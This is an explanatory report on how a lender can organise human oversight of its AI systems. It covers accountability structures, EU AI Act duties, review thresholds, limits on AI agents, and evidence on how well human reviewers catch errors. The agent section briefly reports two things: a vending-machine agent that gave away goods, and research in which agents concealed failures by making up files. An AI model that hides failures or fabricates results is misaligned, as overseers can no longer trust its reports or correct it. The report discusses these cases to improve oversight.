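A large lender may have dozens of AI systems, for scoring, fraud, marketing and customer service, and has to decide whether one body should oversee them all. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) compares the options. A central body can apply the same standard everywhere and makes it clear who is accountable, but it becomes a bottleneck if every decision has to go through it. Letting each department decide for itself is quicker and uses local knowledge. The fraud team, for example, probably knows better than any central committee how criminals will respond to a new rule. But some departments will be much stricter than others.

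In a mixed arrangement, the central body handles high-risk systems and departments handle the rest. Spink and Davis find that larger companies tend to adopt this, while smaller ones favour central control. They suggest that many organisations should begin with a dedicated central body and later move its work into ordinary management as staff gain experience. The Australian Tax Office first relied on its existing risk and strategy committees, then decided it needed stronger arrangements and set up a dedicated committee for data and analytics.

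A mixed arrangement works only if someone classifies the systems correctly. A department that wants to avoid the central committee has a reason to describe its new system as low-risk. Spink and Davis recommend a single point of entry at which staff must register every proposed use of AI. The central committee should also classify systems itself, or at least check a sample of the departments' classifications.

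The evidence for central bodies is weaker than it looks. Australia's financial regulator reviewed 624 uses of AI at 23 firms, and associated the most mature firms with a centralised approach and clear ownership, including an AI committee or council. But the regulator presumably judged maturity partly by whether a firm had a committee. Spink and Davis also cite a survey in which organisations with an AI governance committee reported fewer problems when developing AI systems. Organisations with larger AI governance programmes are more likely to have a committee, so their extra staff may explain the difference.

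### A committee or one accountable person

A company with a central committee still has to decide who answers for a bad decision. A committee brings together people who notice different problems. A lawyer may see that a lending model's inputs could stand in for race, while a statistician may see that the model was never tested on young borrowers. But when a decision goes wrong, each member can point out that the others agreed to it.

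In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016 and later for most other financial firms. Regulators approve people for the most senior roles, and the bank must set out in writing what each of them is responsible for. When a bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can fine that manager if they prove the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

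A regulator has already used the regime to fine an executive responsible for technology. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly, and had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive who buys a scoring model from an outside company could make the same mistake.

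The written statement of responsibilities is probably the most useful part of the regime for a company with AI systems. It settles who will have to explain a failure before one happens, when nobody yet has a reason to avoid the job. It needs careful drafting because the regime assigns responsibility by area of business, and a scoring model could plausibly belong to the executive for lending, technology or risk. Personal liability also gives executives a reason to block useful systems or to spend time collecting reports that would look good in an investigation.

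A company can combine a committee's knowledge with one person's responsibility. The committee questions a proposal and records any objections, and a single executive makes the decision and answers for it. The committee should not decide by vote, because an executive who lost the vote could reasonably refuse to take the blame.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on who may oversee a high-risk system, a category that includes AI for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 14 concerns the system itself. Under the current text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

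- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the official text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The Act calls them "natural persons", so a company that names a committee should probably also name its members. Otherwise the deployer may organise its staff as it likes. If the deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or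 fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

A financial institution meets the duty to monitor an AI system by following the governance rules already set by EU financial law. But before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must assess how it could affect fundamental rights. The lender must also describe how people will oversee the system, and how it will handle complaints and internal governance if the risks materialise.

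Neither article requires the overseer to be independent. A lender could apparently comply by appointing the head of lending, if that person had the necessary training, authority and support. American bank guidance has much less legal force than the AI Act, but it does recommend independence. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, the Act requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

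The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The new date for high-risk AI inside products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry body. The amendment did not change the abilities that Article 14 requires.

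### Who does the job in practice

Many companies have not clearly assigned AI oversight to anyone. Spink and Davis cite the Responsible AI Index 2025, an Australian survey. Only a quarter of the organisations in it had clearly defined roles for AI responsibility, although 77% believed they were able to design and build AI systems responsibly.

Committees are more common. In the same index, 33% of 418 respondents had a risk or governance committee for AI, compared with 90% of the 50 leading organisations. The research firm Gartner found in 2024 that 55% of 1,808 respondents worldwide had an AI board, while the International Association of Privacy Professionals found in 2025 that 39% of 670 respondents had an AI governance committee. These surveys mostly reflect larger organisations. About 98% of Australian businesses are small or medium-sized, and Spink and Davis think the share with a committee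 is probably much lower across the whole economy.

In a 2024 McKinsey survey of 1,491 people, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said that the chief executive oversaw AI governance, and 17% said that the board did. On average they named two leaders, the kind of split that Schuett warns against. All these figures are at least a year old, and they don't measure whether the people or committees could stop a system.

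### Decision rights for the lender

The lender can avoid much of this confusion by assigning decisions instead of a general duty of "oversight". The list below shows who owns each decision and who can challenge it.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Depart from the score on one loan | A senior credit officer, at the underwriter's request and with a written reason | Risk staff, who review a sample of the reasons |
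| Release a new version, or change its goal or cut-off | The head of lending | The chief risk officer, who can veto it |
| Put AI to a new use, such as interviewing applicants | The head of lending, after the oversight committee has questioned the plan | The chief risk officer, who can veto it |
| Suspend the model | The head of lending, the chief risk officer or the lead developer, each acting alone | The oversight committee, but only afterwards |
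| Restart the model | The head of lending | The chief risk officer, who must agree |
| Choose what to audit | The chief auditor, with the board's audit committee | No manager |

The head of lending is the named executive here, despite having the most to gain from the model, because they control how the company uses it and should therefore answer for the harm it does. If the chief risk officer took that role, the lending department could treat risk as someone else's job, and the chief risk officer would be judging decisions that were partly their own. Schuett's scheme similarly gives ultimate responsibility to the executive who runs the activity.

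This choice makes the chief risk officer's veto essential, but the veto offers little protection if the head of lending can influence the chief risk officer's pay or appointment. The chief risk officer should report both to the chief executive and directly to the board's risk committee. The chief executive needs the power to settle disputes, because a risk department can be wrong too. But a chief executive who overrules a veto should do so in writing and send a copy to the directors, who have their own duties to monitor the company.

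The oversight committee has no vote in this arrangement. The chief risk officer chairs it and is accountable for the quality of its tests, much like the chairperson of Earnest's new team. Committee members can record their objections, and the auditors can later compare those objections with what happened.

A lender with 30 employees will not have a chief auditor and may not have a chief risk officer. Spink and Davis suggest that a small organisation can manage with one accountable executive and a small working group or outside advisers. One person can then hold several roles, but whoever builds the model or earns a bonus from it should not be the only person who checks it. A small lender could pay an outside reviewer to test the model once a year and report to the owners.

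One person can suspend the model, but restarting it takes two, because a mistaken suspension usually does less harm than leaving a faulty model running. During a mistaken suspension, applicants wait while underwriters work through the files by hand, which is expensive but usually reversible. A faulty model can refuse or overcharge thousands of people before a committee meets. The developer who first notices a fault may be junior to everyone who wants the model to stay on, so the lender should also tell staff in advance how serious a fault must be before they suspend the model.

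## When a person should step in

A lender may need a person to review one of its model's outputs, to override that output, to stop the model, or to withdraw approval for its use. People often call all four "stepping in", but they require different evidence. An underwriter who finds one wrong score has good reason to override it, but little reason to stop a model that may have scored 2,000 other applicants correctly that day. A statistician who finds that the model overstates the incomes of self-employed applicants has good reason to stop it, even if no single file looks alarming.

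| Decision | Evidence that should trigger it | Who decides at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Review one output | A high enough chance that it is wrong, given what a mistake would cost | The head of lending sets a threshold in advance, subject to the chief risk officer's veto, and software applies it |
| Override the output | A fact about this applicant that the model lacked or misread | A senior credit officer, who writes down the reason |
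| Stop the system | A pattern of errors, or a single act outside the system's permissions | The head of lending, the chief risk officer or the lead developer, acting alone |
| Renew or withdraw approval | A change in the model, its use or its surroundings, or the end of the approved period | The head of lending, if the chief risk officer agrees |

The lender has to decide hundreds or thousands of times a day whether to review an output. Nobody can deliberate over each case, so the lender needs a rule.

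### A rule for reviewing one output

If reviewers cost nothing and never made mistakes, the lender could review everything. In practice they take time, miss some errors and occasionally turn a right decision into a wrong one. Suppose the model has approved a loan, and let:

- *p* be the chance that the approval is wrong;
- *L* be the loss from a wrong approval;
- *d* be the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong approval;
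- *f* be the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one;
- *M* be the loss from spoiling a right one;
- *c* be the cost of the review.

Without a review, the lender's expected loss is *pL*. With one, it pays for the review, still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses an error, and sometimes loses a good customer:

*expected loss with review = c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fM*

Review pays when this is less than *pL*, which rearranges to:

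*p > (fM + c) / (dL + fM)*

If the reviewer is perfect, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0, and the rule simplifies to *p > c/L*. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses this version. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also accounts for errors that remain after review, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a financial document, because the cost of a mistake and the reviewer's skill vary.

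Whether a loan approval is worth reviewing depends partly on how good the reviewer is. Suppose a wrong approval costs the lender 10,000, losing a good customer costs 2,000, and a review costs 50. A perfect reviewer would be worth using whenever the chance of error exceeded 0.5%. If imperfect reviewers also wrongly reject one in ten good loans, the threshold is about 4.0% for a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong approvals and about 11.4% for one who corrects only 20%. An approval with an 8% chance of being wrong is therefore worth sending to the better of these two reviewers but not to the weaker one.

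Most of the threshold comes from correct approvals that reviewers wrongly overturn. Even if the better reviewer worked for free, reviewing a loan with less than a 3.2% chance of error would lose money. If that reviewer overturned only one correct approval in 50, the threshold would fall from 4.0% to 1.5%. A lender that wants to review more loans may therefore gain more from teaching its reviewers to leave correct decisions alone than from making them faster.

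*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates error checks in the American food assistance programme, also found that reviewers' skill matters a great deal. In the simulation, software flags suspect payments and people try to correct them, each with an 80% success rate. When the software's rate of catching detectable errors fell to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached their target using AI-flagged review alone, and 25 did so by combining it with ordinary review. When the reviewers' success rate fell to 60% instead, the numbers were 17 and 24. A company that invests only in better flags is therefore neglecting its reviewers' skill, which is about as important.

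The threshold also depends on the model's decision. If the model rejects an applicant, the costs are reversed: a wrong rejection loses a good customer (2,000), and overturning a correct one lets in a bad borrower (10,000). With the better reviewer, a rejection is worth reviewing only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 48%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes the general point that one threshold for both kinds of output cannot reflect the difference in their costs.

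After the review, the lender needs a different threshold for overriding the model. The reviewer has a new estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, and overriding is worthwhile when that estimate exceeds *M/(L + M)*. For an approval this is about 17%, so the reviewer does not have to be sure that the model made a mistake. For a rejection it is about 83%. The new estimate should rest on something that the model did not take into account, such as a payslip that the software misread. A feeling that the applicant is reliable is much weaker evidence.

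### More cases than reviewers can handle

Suppose the rule flags 400 cases a day and each takes 15 minutes to review. The lender needs 100 reviewer hours a day, or about 17 people if each can do six hours of careful work. Five reviewers would have only 30 hours between them, enough for 120 cases.

The lender would usually do better to review 120 cases properly than to rush through all 400 in four and a half minutes each. If rushing cuts the share of errors that reviewers correct from 60% to 20%, the threshold rises to 11.4%, and many of the reviews are no longer worth doing.

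It should not simply choose the 120 cases most likely to be wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that a company with a fixed number of reviews should spend them where they save the most. In the lender's case, the saving is:

*value of a review = p(dL + fM) − (fM + c)*

With the better reviewer, checking an ordinary loan with a 15% chance of error is worth 680, while checking a larger loan with only a 6% chance is worth 842 if a mistake on it would cost 30,000. Reviewers should look at the larger loan first. Each extra reviewer saves less than the one before, because the cases most worth checking are reviewed first.

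*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that priority should depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error. In a test on public data, when reviewers could check a fifth of the outputs, ranking cases by risk alone did about as well on one measure as ranking them by the value of a review. On another measure, ranking by value did better at every level of review capacity, but that result depends on assumptions about which kinds of error people can fix.

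A review also makes other applicants wait. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the cost of the reviewer's time, so the threshold rises as the queue gets longer. If each review at the lender causes delays that cost another 100, its total cost rises from 50 to 150 and the better reviewer's threshold rises from 4.0% to 5.6%. The head of lending also has to decide whether the 280 cases that nobody reaches should wait until tomorrow or go out unreviewed. Otherwise the reviewers will make that decision themselves after a long day's work.

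### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a realistic value of *p*, and a model's stated confidence may not provide one. A confidence score is well calibrated if outputs with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time. As *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* points out, a score can be well calibrated for small pieces of text but not for a whole document. If software reads 20 fields on a loan application and has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. A lender that applied its 4% threshold to each field would review none of them.

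A small mistake in the estimated error rate can greatly change how much a reviewer checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that reviewed another AI model's drafts. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes and a missed error lost ten hours, so a full check saved time on average when the chance of an error exceeded 4.5%. The reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, but almost every review checked either the whole draft or none of it. At a stated rate of 5%, just above the break-even point, 54% of reviews checked every line. A company that slightly understates the error rate to such a reviewer could lose most of its checking. To learn the true rate, the lender needs to review a random sample of the outputs that its rule did not flag.

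Expected loss can understate the need for human review when a rare error would be catastrophic. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance, on each payment it makes, of wrongly sending out 50 million. The expected loss is 50 per payment, so a perfect reviewer who cost 50 per payment would just break even. But if losing 50 million would bankrupt the company, it should prefer to pay for the review. The company also could not reliably estimate a one-in-a-million chance from a few thousand past payments. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework for bank examiners suggests monitoring both average performance and uncommon events that could do serious harm.

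The rule also treats the risk of error in each output as independent of the others. If a software update makes the model misread one bank's statements, it may get 300 applications wrong for the same reason. Each output may look only slightly doubtful, and the reviewer may be using the same misread figures, so reviewing more files one at a time is a slow way to find the fault.

Finally, *L* and *M* are losses to the lender. On the invented figures, the lender would hardly ever review a rejection, because wrongly refusing someone costs it little. For the applicant, the refusal may mean not being able to buy a car to get to work, and it may be unlawful discrimination. The lender could add the applicant's losses to the formula, but a company may not override a person's rights because doing so saves money. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the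 EU's AI Act entitles people to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in decisions that significantly affect them. The Act makes no exception for explanations that cost more than they save. The lender should review any rejection that an applicant disputes, whatever the score, and test its rejections as a group for bias.

### Watching the whole system

Someone therefore has to look at the totals as well as the files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for organising this. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that a company must explicitly assign to people, and measures its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe.

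The framework describes at least three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct or block individual outputs before they do harm. People in the systemic layer study results over days or weeks, and can retrain the system or redesign the work around it. People in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. In every layer, overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor again to see what their intervention changed.

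Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who notices that the tool has misread a scan judges the risk to that patient, overrides the tool and changes the report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns in such mistakes. A governance committee can then limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the supplier. These later steps depend on radiologists reporting mistakes as well as correcting them, because otherwise the committee may never learn that they are all fixing the same fault.

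The framework can also help a company find out why nobody stepped in. Overseers will miss a problem if the relevant information never reaches them or if they overlook or misinterpret it. To act on a problem they have detected, they need authority, skill and willingness, much as Sterz and colleagues argued, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. Each failure has its own remedy. For example, an underwriter whose screen leaves out the model's confidence score needs a clearer screen rather than training, but a clearer screen will not help if the underwriter's manager punishes delays.

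The evidence for the framework is limited to worked examples. The researchers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. This finding is useful, but it does not show that companies using the framework suffer fewer harms.

The hiring example also shows that the framework needs a numerical threshold for stepping in, which everyone agrees on in advance. In the example, an AI system scores video interviews and may underrate people with poor audio or a first language other than English. Hiring managers can ignore its score for one applicant, while technicians and compliance officers can stop the system. But all of them must decide when to act based on their duties, training and discretion. Relying on discretion is risky when stopping the system would annoy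 a senior manager. An agreed threshold makes it harder to explain away bad results.

The lender could set such a number by re-checking a random 100 of each day's decisions. If it normally finds about two mistakes, chance alone would produce six or more on about one day in 65, and eight or more on about one day in a thousand. It could require staff to call the chief risk officer at six mistakes and suspend the model at eight. Staff would still need judgment below those limits, since five mistakes that all involve self-employed applicants are more worrying than five unrelated ones. Some events, such as a payment the system had no permission to make, should stop the system the first time they happen.

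### When a system needs fresh approval

A system can stay below every error limit and still be doing a job that nobody approved. Erpenbach argues in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system may keep its approval, its documents and its place on the risk register while its role changes. For example, staff may start ranking documents with a tool meant for summarising them, which carries different legal risks. A tool adopted to support a decision can also end up making it, because people defer to its output and sign off as a formality.

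Erpenbach recommends what she calls a functional continuity review, a periodic check that the system is still shaping the same decision, with the same risks, as when the company approved it. Updates to the model, changes of supplier and new connections to other software may also reopen the approval. At the lender, the following changes should do so:

- **The model.** The supplier or the lender's own developers release a new version, or add a new source of data.
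- **The use.** The head of lending wants to use a score built for car loans to set credit card limits, or to let the system reject applicants without an underwriter.
- **The context.** Interest rates jump, a recession begins, or the lender starts serving people unlike those in the training data.
- **The reliance on it.** Underwriters used to override 8% of scores and now override 1%. The model may have improved, or the underwriters may have stopped thinking.

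The lender knows when a new version is coming, but underwriters can gradually change how much they rely on a score without anyone announcing it. Approval should therefore also expire on a fixed date, perhaps after a year. To renew it, the head of lending has to show that the system is still doing its approved job, so the risk department does not have to prove that it has changed.

Requiring full approval for every small update would be slow, and staff would look for ways around it. The lender could run each new version on the same 1,000 past applications and seek full approval only if more than, say, ten decisions changed, or if the changes mainly affected one group. A cloud supplier may change a model without warning, so the contract should require notice. In revised guidance, American regulators also expect banks to validate and monitor the models they buy, according to PYMNTS's *Banks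 Can’t Outsource Judgment to Algorithms*.

The rules for AI agents and other newer systems are looser. Morrison Foerster explain that under the OCC's November framework, a bank may record what a system is for, which data it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it, both before use and after any material change. The AI Act goes further for credit scoring by requiring lenders to update their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights when circumstances change. Gardhouse and colleagues object that even an updated assessment is done only once or periodically, while an AI agent may regularly change its behaviour.

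### AI agents that act faster than people can follow

In 2025 Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small vending machine in its office. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, the model repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the machine lost money. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but lost over $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. Newer models are more capable, but the episode shows a gap in the review rule. The loss on one metal cube is smaller than the cost of checking the sale, so under the rule no one would check any of these sales, however many the model made.

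The OCC's framework distinguishes approval by a person before an action takes effect ("human-in-the-loop") from active monitoring by a person who has the authority and practical ability to intervene ("human-on-the-loop"). Fast agents make both difficult. Suppose the lender's agent handles 2,000 applications a day and takes 30 steps on each, such as requesting documents and updating records. A person who spent one minute checking each step would need 1,000 hours to check one day's 60,000 steps. If the agent keeps asking one person for permission, that person is likely to stop paying close attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls approval fatigue. Someone who only monitors the agent may not understand a mistake until the agent has repeated it 500 times.

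People therefore have to do more of the work before the agent starts. In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework that advises companies to limit in advance an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The lender could allow its agent to pay out at most 200,000 an hour, and only to accounts in the borrower's name. Separate software should enforce these limits and halt the agent when it reaches one, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may misunderstand its limits too.

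Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency stops will work well for agents, because the company has to specify the triggers in advance and agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. A cap on payments partly meets this objection because it limits the damage whatever the cause. But it does not prevent harm that an agent can do while staying under the cap, such as wrongly telling thousands of applicants that they do not qualify. Stopping the agent can also leave a task half done, with the money sent but the contract unsigned, so the lender needs a plan for finishing or undoing such tasks by hand.

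IMDA, the Singaporean agency that wrote the framework, recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. For the lender, these would include paying out a large loan and reporting a borrower's default to a credit bureau. The list should be short, because each request takes attention away from the others. Mitchell and colleagues suggest leaving checks that need no judgment to software, such as whether a payment matches the approved amount. They also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work so that a person can review related actions together. The lender could also hold large payments for a few hours to give people time to cancel them.

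People can check the remaining actions only afterwards, by sampling. Reviewing a random 1% of its agent's 60,000 daily steps would take the lender ten hours a day. A fault that affects one step in 100 will appear in the sample about six times a day. A fault that affects one step in 10,000 has about a 6% chance of appearing on a given day, so it will take about 17 days on average to surface, and the agent will have made the mistake about 100 times by then. Sampling therefore suits common, minor errors. The lender should sample more heavily from steps that involve money or refusals, and rely on limits and prior approval for mistakes that it could not tolerate 100 times.

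Reviewers should check the raw record of an agent's actions as well as the agent's own summary. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files, and suggest checking the summaries against the logs. They also recommend planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. IMDA advises companies to audit their human oversight regularly, because people tend to trust capable agents too much and an approval step is of little use if the approver has stopped reading the requests.

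## How well human reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who reads every request may still approve the wrong ones. The lender's figures for how often a reviewer corrects a wrong output or spoils a right one were only examples, but researchers have measured both rates in real people.

Researchers have also measured overall accuracy, which is easy to misread. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for cases where people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy" for cases where the combination does better than either alone. If a lender's underwriters make fewer mistakes with a model than without it, that is augmentation, but they could achieve it simply by copying a model more accurate than they are. To find out whether the underwriters improve on the model, the lender has to compare the accuracy of their decisions with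 the model's.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its work less carefully. It can cause errors of omission, such as an underwriter missing a forged payslip because the software raised no alert. It can also cause errors of commission, such as rejecting an applicant because the software misread their income, even though the correct figure is in the file.

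Experienced reviewers are also misled by wrong AI suggestions, though less than inexperienced ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

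People can also trust a system too little and overrule it when it is right, so Vaccaro and colleagues looked at the net effect across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the lender's underwriters do.

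The result depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
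| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI. Companies usually adopt a system for the tasks it does better than their staff, so the staff who review its output may be poor at judging when to distrust it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

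### Overrides in hiring and bail

Experiments may understate what people know in their own jobs. A hiring manager who has met the applicant, for example, has information that the scoring software lacks. Two older field studies looked at whether people use such knowledge well when they override a score.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Recruits stayed about 25% longer after the firms adopted it. Longer stays matter in these jobs because the typical recruit left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

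The 445 managers often passed over better-rated applicants. The people hired by managers who made more of these exceptions left sooner, by about 6% for each standard deviation in the rate of exceptions. The researchers found no sign that these hires made up for it with higher output per hour. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Those rated green stayed about 14% longer than the red-rated applicants hired ahead of them, and those rated yellow stayed about 12% longer.

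Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so some apparent overrides may have been green applicants turning the job down. The managers also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Managers who hire for more complex jobs may have more useful knowledge to add.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in an American city where an algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. Judges were legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so the study could measure success by how often released defendants did either.

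Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges released many people whom stricter judges would have detained. The researchers used those releases to estimate what detained defendants would have done, which let them compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest.

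On average, the judges' choices increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges and had similar years of experience, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

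To identify its good reviewers, a company therefore has to check how their overrides turned out, not just count them. A lender has the same gap in its data as the court, because an applicant it rejects never gets the chance to repay. Assigning files to underwriters at random would let the lender compare the underwriters in much the same way.

### Experiments with newer models

The job test and the bail algorithm produced simple ratings. A language model can support its answer with a fluent explanation and a list of sources, and on many tasks it is more accurate than the person checking it. Recent experiments have tested whether human reviewers can still improve on the model's answers.

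Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave more than 420 people questions on knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer of the human raters was correct on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect rule for choosing between them could therefore have added about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy, but choosing by stated confidence added only 0.4. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed a person.

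The experimenters then showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but did not significantly improve it where the AI was wrong, so people had mostly become better at copying the AI.

Doctors showed more independence in an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Of their 736 answers, they corrected 110 wrong ones and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

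That is a good result for the doctors, but a less encouraging one for anybody who hoped they would catch the AI's errors. The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong 92 times and that the doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those cases, or 34%. In all 31, the doctor had already answered correctly without the AI. When the AI was right, the doctors ended with a wrong answer about 10% of the time. With the lender's example costs, reviewers like these would be worth using on an approval only if the chance that it was wrong exceeded about 7%.

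In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues asked 66 law students to check debt cases in which the defendant had never responded. Students who used an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which quoted the relevant lines of the case file, were more accurate and about 26% faster than students without it, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven legal requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than either the students or the assistant alone, although their lead over the assistant was not statistically significant.

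People can also improve on AI systems' results by choosing between their answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI teammates and gave an answer that differed from both AI answers only 7.7% of the time, yet the teams did better than their best AI member. The table summarizes these results.

| Study and task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
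| Xu and colleagues: questions on which the AI was least confident | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Worledge and colleagues: date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| *AI, Take the Wheel*: general questions | Just over a third | About three quarters (best AI on the team) | 81.7% |

In every row, people did better with AI than without it, which matches the older studies, but they seldom did much better than the AI alone. In the second row, their lead over the AI is less than one question on a 122-question test. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a medical trial with a similar result, in which doctors who used AI did better than those who used conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

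None of these experiments took place inside a company, and all the named models are now well behind the best. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot.

### What helps people catch mistakes

Quoted sources helped the law students because they could check a detail such as the date of last payment by looking at the quoted page. Doctors were easily misled because a medical source can be genuine and relevant without showing that the diagnosis is right. When doctors with a correct answer saw a wrong one from the AI, they gave up their own in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI, but in only 2 of 25 if they did not. The difference is very large, although the numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the sources at random.

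Explanations can help reviewers work quickly but make them less accurate, which may be because they give reviewers a reason not to read the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Those who saw relevant passages worked faster than those with the full document and were about as accurate. Those who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also worked quickly, but they trusted the AI too much and made more mistakes.

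In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people catch an AI's errors on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. They corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, so they still missed more than half. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can find the flaw in a bad explanation by thinking it through.

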